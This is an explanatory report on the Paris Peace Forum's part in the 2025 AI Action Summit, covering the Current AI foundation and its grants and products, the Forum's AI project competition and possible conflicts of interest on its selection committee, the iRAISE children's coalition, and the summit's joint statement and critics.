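Tisné is the strongest link between the Forum and Current AI. In November he was both a summit envoy and the head of AI Collaborative, which belongs to the philanthropic network of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. In February he was also Current AI's founder, and AI Collaborative was one of its core partners. He helped prepare the official agenda on public interest AI while running an organisation that would help fund the result. Nobody seems to have hidden this, and it probably made the project easier to organise. But with a government mandate and access to money, he could have pursued the idea without the Forum.

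Dhar's McGovern Foundation became a core partner too, as did the French government, which Barrot had represented on the panel. So three of the nine panellists came from organisations that later formed the core of Current AI. Dhar had also given an informal talk to the Forum's project leaders earlier in 2024.

Microsoft, Amazon and the Gates Foundation all sent speakers to the panel, but none of them is on the list of partners and supporters at Current AI's launch. Amini and InstaDeep are not on it either. If the Forum's sessions served partly to recruit funders, they did not bring in three of the richest organisations on the stage. Google did join, but its AI laboratory, DeepMind, had been at the roundtable on company promises, not on this panel.

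Some overlap was likely in any case, because many of the Forum's speakers came from the governments and foundations that a French-led AI fund would approach first. Slovenia, for example, sent its president to the Forum and later became a country partner, but there is no sign that one led to the other.

### What Current AI has done since

Current AI did not announce an interim committee until May 2025, three months after its launch, and in July it took part in a national AI conference in Morocco, one of its partner countries (Current AI, 2025). Its chief executive is now Ayah Bdeir, who founded the educational electronics company littleBits. Bdeir writes in *Biography* that she also led AI strategy at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser.

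Under Bdeir, Current AI describes its aim as a "public option" for AI, a free and open alternative to private companies' products. It has started with languages. Bdeir argues that the dominance of English in large models excludes most of the world's cultures, and that technology companies build multilingual models to expand their markets, without regard for consent. Missionary Bible translations in some Indigenous languages have become training data before the communities consented.

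Current AI's first product was Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that answers spoken questions without an internet connection. Current AI developed it with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme, and they demonstrated a prototype in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026). The device works in 22 Indian languages, and others can build on its open-source design. Its models run on the device, so users don't depend on a distant data centre. That helps with one form of unequal access, but it does not give local developers the computing power to train their own models.

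In July 2026 Current AI launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, assembled it in seven weeks, each contributing a part such as safety tools or computing power. The chatbot runs on Apertus, a Swiss public language model. *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, from EPFL, a Swiss federal institute of technology, calls the chatbot an experimental prototype and the first milestone in a 12-month effort to build an easy-to-use product entirely from open-source components. Current AI also has an agreement with Sakana AI to develop open technology for Japanese and for communities in the Global South that the large models neglect.

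These projects go beyond the plan Kahn described in February 2025, which was for a foundation that would make grants. Current AI now also builds products, so it competes with companies that give their models away to gain market share. The Next Web considers it an open question whether a non-profit can keep up with them.

The grants began in June 2026, sixteen months after the launch. Four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon shared $3.2 million. Their work includes datasets for more than 50 African languages, tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory, and ways to audit AI systems. This is close to what Kallot had asked for, at least on data and funding. Bdeir acknowledges that none of the four has fully solved the problem of who owns the data.

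The Next Web called this spending modest, and $3.2 million is less than 1% of the $400 million announced. The comparison is a little unfair, because it leaves out the cost of the device and the chatbot, and funders often pay out their commitments over several years. When asked whether so small a sum could make a difference, Bdeir replied that "scale is not always the measure" and called the focus on scale "the Big Tech paradigm".

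The reply is a reasonable defence of small grants, since a dataset for a language with few speakers may not cost much and a community may prefer a small project it controls. But it doesn't explain why the first grants took sixteen months, and Current AI also justifies itself partly by scale. Bdeir's biography describes the partnership as a way to prove that public interest AI "can exist at scale", and the $2.5 billion target still stands. In July 2026 The Next Web put total commitments at just over $400 million, about what the partners had announced at the launch. If the five years run from February 2025, Current AI has until early 2030 to find roughly $2.1 billion more.

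## Which AI projects did the Forum choose, and what did it bring to the summit?

The Forum's most visible contribution to the summit was an exhibition of 50 AI projects in the Grand Palais, the Paris hall where the delegates met. The Forum chose the projects through an open competition, the Call for AI Projects. It also hosted or co-hosted seven events around the summit, including four on Africa or developing countries, and launched a coalition on AI and children at one of the seven.

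### How the competition worked

The Forum announced the competition on 30 August 2024, opened it on 3 September and closed it on 7 October. Entrants had to be organisations with a project that was at least in its pilot phase, had some international dimension and used AI for the public good. The Paris Peace Forum's *Call for AI Projects* (2024) offered winners a booth at the summit, a chance to speak and introductions to experts and officials, but no project funding. Winners had to pay for their own travel and accommodation, though they could apply for help, with priority given to non-profits from the Global South.

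The competition drew 770 submissions from 111 countries, a figure the Forum publicised at its November meeting. Its general call for projects the following year drew 328, according to the Paris Peace Forum. Organisations could submit as many applications as they liked, so probably fewer than 770 took part. Fifty submissions won, about 6.5% of the total.

The Paris Peace Forum had planned to start reviewing submissions in October and announce the winners in mid-December. On 11 November, it still said that experts would "soon review" the submissions. It published the list in mid-January, less than four weeks before the summit. That was short notice for a small organisation in Nepal or Togo that needed a visa and money for flights, unless the Forum had told the winners privately before then.

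### The 50 winners

The Forum sorted the winners into five themes:

| Theme | Winners | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The UN's Sustainable Development Goals | 18 | Enfarm, a soil sensor meant to help farmers in Southeast Asia use less fertiliser |
| Governance, ethics and crisis response | 14 | InstaGeo, which uses satellite data to predict where locusts will breed |
| Trust, information and security | 13 | Factstream AI, which simplifies and translates legal texts for refugees |
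| Work and well-being | 3 | Phantom, a safety application for factories |
| Culture | 2 | A more accessible museum visit at Québec's fine arts museum |

Very few of these projects are about the safety of AI itself. Of the 13 under trust and security, only MIT's AI Risk Repository covers the risks of AI in general. Most of the others monitor media, help journalists or make public information easier to use. This may be partly because the entry rules excluded academic research without a plan for implementation, and much AI safety work is research.

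The Paris Peace Forum emphasized in its announcement that 22 of the 28 countries represented are in the Global South, but those 22 countries supplied 24 winners, while the six rich countries supplied 26. The United States had 12, more than the whole of Africa with 11. The country labels are debatable, though. The announcement lists a proposed fund for African-language AI as American, while the Forum's summit guide places it in South Africa. Counting it as South African would make the split even and put Africa one ahead of the United States. Several European and American winners also work mainly in poorer countries. For example, a Swiss foundation monitors community radio in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo for hate speech.

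Hugging Face won with AI Energy Star Ratings, a scheme to encourage developers, companies and users to consider the environmental impact of AI systems. It fits the French energy minister's call in November for frugality. AymurAI, from the Argentine organisation DataGénero, removes personal details from court records so that courts can publish them. It focuses on cases of gender-based violence, where publication could expose victims but secrecy makes it hard to see how judges treat them.

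The UN's innovation lab Global Pulse showed DISHA, which compares satellite images taken before and after a flood or earthquake to find the damage and direct aid. Phoenix lets peace mediators follow what people are saying on social media without needing technical skills. It also features in GZERO Media's *Groundbreaking AI projects showcased at AI Action Summit in Paris*.

OpenMined, an American non-profit that develops ways to study data without exposing it, exhibited its work with the Christchurch Call, an initiative by governments and technology companies against terrorist and violent extremist content online. The project examines whether recommendation algorithms contribute to radicalisation and looks for ways to limit it. Outsiders normally can't study these algorithms because companies keep them and their user data private. In OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit*,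 two of its leaders describe presenting the project to government and industry representatives. The account is positive about the week as a whole, but it covers side events at far greater length than the booth and doesn't mention any partner or funder OpenMined found there.

There is little evidence of what the exhibition did for the other winners. The Paris Peace Forum's *2025 Activity Report* (2026) claims hundreds of media mentions for the projects but describes what happened afterwards to only a few of them. For example, the Forum later helped MAHAAM, a Moroccan company that uses AI to help industry cut emissions, get a place on a panel at a governance conference in Marrakech. The Forum also says that an agency under the French prime minister recognised four of the 50 projects, but it does not name the four.

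### Who chose them

The selection committee had nine members. Two worked for the Forum, and one of them, deputy director general Fabienne Hara, chaired the committee. The others came from organizations such as the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, the Global Center on AI Governance and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

Four of the winning projects came from organisations that had a senior figure on the committee:

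- **Microsoft:** Teresa Hutson, a vice president, was a member. The company won with Project Guacamaya, which monitors deforestation in the Amazon.
- **UNESCO:** Gabriela Ramos, an assistant director-general, was a member. UNESCO won with a lesson-planning assistant for teachers in sub-Saharan Africa.
- **Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team and ILDA:** Fabrizio Scrollini was acting co-director of the first and chaired the board of the second, a Latin American open data organisation. The mapping group won with a tool for disaster response, and ILDA with a project on AI regulation.

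Microsoft also helped build a fifth winner, the Carter Center's system for sorting reports of conflict to support mine clearance.

The published terms of the competition do not require committee members to step aside when the committee considers their own organisation, but they refer applicants to a separate set of rules, which may. It isn't known whether Hutson, Ramos and Scrollini took part in the decisions on these projects. The overlap is not evidence of favouritism, since large and experienced organisations tend to write strong applications, and few experts in this field have no ties to any applicant. But when a competition rejects 14 of every 15 entries, its organisers have good reason to tell applicants how they handle such ties, and a published note on who abstained would have shown whether the three took part.

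### AI in the Scale-Up Program

The Forum also supports a smaller group of ten projects for longer through its Scale-Up Program. Each project gets a year of non-financial support, with two volunteer mentors, workshops, and help approaching funders. Two of the ten projects the Forum announced on 11 November 2024 were AI projects, and both were also among the 50 winners.

C Minds, a Mexican organisation, combines AI with Indigenous conservation practices to protect jaguars and their habitat in Yucatán. Dalil, from the Lebanese group Siren, helps fact-checkers and policymakers in the Middle East and North Africa deal with misinformation. Dalil was the first project in the program to get a second year.

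Both projects grew over the following year, according to the 2025 activity report. C Minds expanded from Yucatán into a regional network across Latin America and the Caribbean, and built a tool that matches conservation projects with funders. Dalil moved into Europe and the Western Balkans and passed 400 expert users. These results come from the Forum and the projects, and they don't show how much the support contributed. C Minds' founder, Constanza Gómez Mont, called the mentors "instrumental for this year's growth", but Dalil's expansion into the Balkans was already under way when the Forum chose it in November.

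### The Forum's events at the summit

On the morning of 10 February, the Forum held a 45-minute closed session on AI in Africa with the World Economic Forum and the French-African Foundation. It was meant to continue the talks of 12 November and cover infrastructure, governance, innovation and possible partnerships. The next afternoon, the Forum co-organised a closed meeting of ministers from Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries that promotes digital development. The ministers discussed internet access and broadband, which matter for the AI divide because people without a connection can make little use of cheap computing power.

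Also on 11 February, the Forum, AFD and Togo's digital ministry presented AI projects for health, farming and education. That evening the Forum co-hosted an invitation-only dinner on false news on African social media. It had opened its programme on 9 February with a reception it organised with Boston Consulting Group. It also ran the roundtable on AI and cybersecurity.

This programme matches the Forum's stated aim of giving the Global South a larger part in the summit. However, the Africa session, the ministers' meeting and the dinner were all private, and the Forum reports their subjects but no decisions. African officials and entrepreneurs had access to these events, but it is hard to tell what they asked for or whether anyone agreed to it.

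### The coalition on AI and children

The children's coalition has the longest record of any Forum summit initiative outside cybersecurity. The Forum launched it on 10 February with everyone.AI, one of the 50 winners, which studies how AI affects children's development. The coalition's premise is that children's brains are especially adaptable, so AI could help them learn or disrupt how they develop thinking and social skills. The coalition was to produce evidence-based guidelines for AI systems that children use, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025).

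The alliance is now called iRAISE (the International Research-driven Alliance for AI Serving Every Child). Its members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, nine governments, UNICEF and UNESCO. The children's rights group 5Rights was a founding signatory of its call to action. The large AI companies are useful members because they can change their products directly. But they also have a commercial interest in young users, and they are helping to write the guidance on how to treat these users.

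Most of the coalition's known work so far consists of meetings and statements. It held two sessions at the Forum's October 2025 edition, with speakers from OpenAI, Google and UNICEF. According to the activity report, the speakers called for a global alliance on AI and children, although the Forum had launched one eight months earlier. The report does not list any guidelines that member companies had adopted. In June 2026, during France's G7 presidency, the coalition presented a Youth Manifesto by 95 young people from around the world, according to a Forum press statement reported by Media India Group. The event was meant to help turn research and young people's views into design standards for AI models, so those standards were still to come.

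France has since started a separate coalition of governments on the same subject. The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) describes a group of 18 states, chaired at its launch by France, Spain and Kenya, with several UN agencies. The member states can pass laws, which the Forum's coalition, iRAISE, cannot do.

### What the summit agreed, and who refused to sign

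The summit ended with a joint statement signed by 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists six priorities, starting with "Promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides". The statement links this priority to the public interest AI platform that became Current AI. It also welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and proposes a network of observatories on AI and jobs. It gives no amounts or deadlines for any of these measures.

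The signatories give safety one short paragraph, in which they say that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, and note the voluntary commitments companies made there. They promise only to keep addressing risks to reliable information and to continue work on transparency. They set no new requirement for developers of the most powerful systems. Neither access nor safety received a binding commitment, but a new, funded institution was created for access.

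China signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom, which hosted the first summit, did not. This weakened the statement considerably, because all five companies the Forum named at its November roundtable on safety promises are based in those two countries.

Safety was more prominent in the events around the summit than in the statement. In the days before the summit, Yoshua Bengio presented the first International AI Safety Report, and on 10 February he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the EU's code of practice, according to OpenMined. Campaigners such as Max Tegmark still wanted binding requirements.

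Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit* (2025) is much more positive. The non-profit brings together AI companies, researchers and charities, and the article's author sat on the summit's steering committee. The article agrees that France moved away from the safety focus of earlier summits, but presents this as a choice to favour open innovation, sustainability and international inclusion. It calls the 60 signatures "a positive and inclusive signal", while conceding that the statement was "high level" and asking how the summits would connect with the work of the G7 and UN. It also praises a pledge by companies on workers' rights, covering people who prepare data for AI systems. Partnership on AI's own guidelines informed the pledge.

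Abeba Birhane, who researches AI accountability and spoke on a summit panel, made a more fundamental criticism in *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*. She welcomes the diverse participation and the choice of themes, but argues that the summit ignored the growing power of a few companies and their links with state surveillance and military AI. In her view, giving the public more AI does not change who controls the technology, and better public datasets may mainly help the companies that already dominate it.

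Birhane also criticises "AI for good" projects that apply AI to the UN's development goals, the largest category in the Forum's competition. Birhane argues that they often create an illusion of progress on problems that need political will and structural change. The objection applies less to the winning project that predicts where locusts will breed, because that is largely a problem of information, which a good model can help to solve. It applies more to another winner, a chatbot for victims of digital violence, which may help the people who use it but cannot make the police or the platforms act.

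Birhane concedes that it might be a mistake to dismiss all such work, and the Forum's list includes projects close to Birhane's own proposals. One winner, Africa Tech Workers Rising, organises content moderators and data workers in Kenya to demand better pay and conditions. Birhane cites UNI Global Union, the organisation behind the project, as one example of how people can push back against harmful uses of AI. However, only three of the 50 winners were about work.

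### AI at the later editions

The Forum has kept AI on its programme and given more attention to misuse and children. At the eighth edition in October 2025, speakers on one panel described a shift from "AI safety" to "AI security", a term they used for threats such as cyberattacks, disinformation and help with making biological or chemical weapons. Five of the ten projects that then joined the Scale-Up Program use AI, up from two the year before. One of them, RAISE SEA, helps leaders in Southeast Asia prepare for AI-related crises.

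The ninth edition, on 10–11 November 2026, had emerging technologies as one of its four tracks and a "Child Summit" alongside the main event, according to Xinhua's *Paris Peace Forum urges global cooperation amid rising pressures on multilateralism* (2026). The Forum had planned many sessions on AI and children. GZERO Media's *Building safer AI products for children* (2026), part of its coverage of the meeting, is about how companies design AI products for young users.
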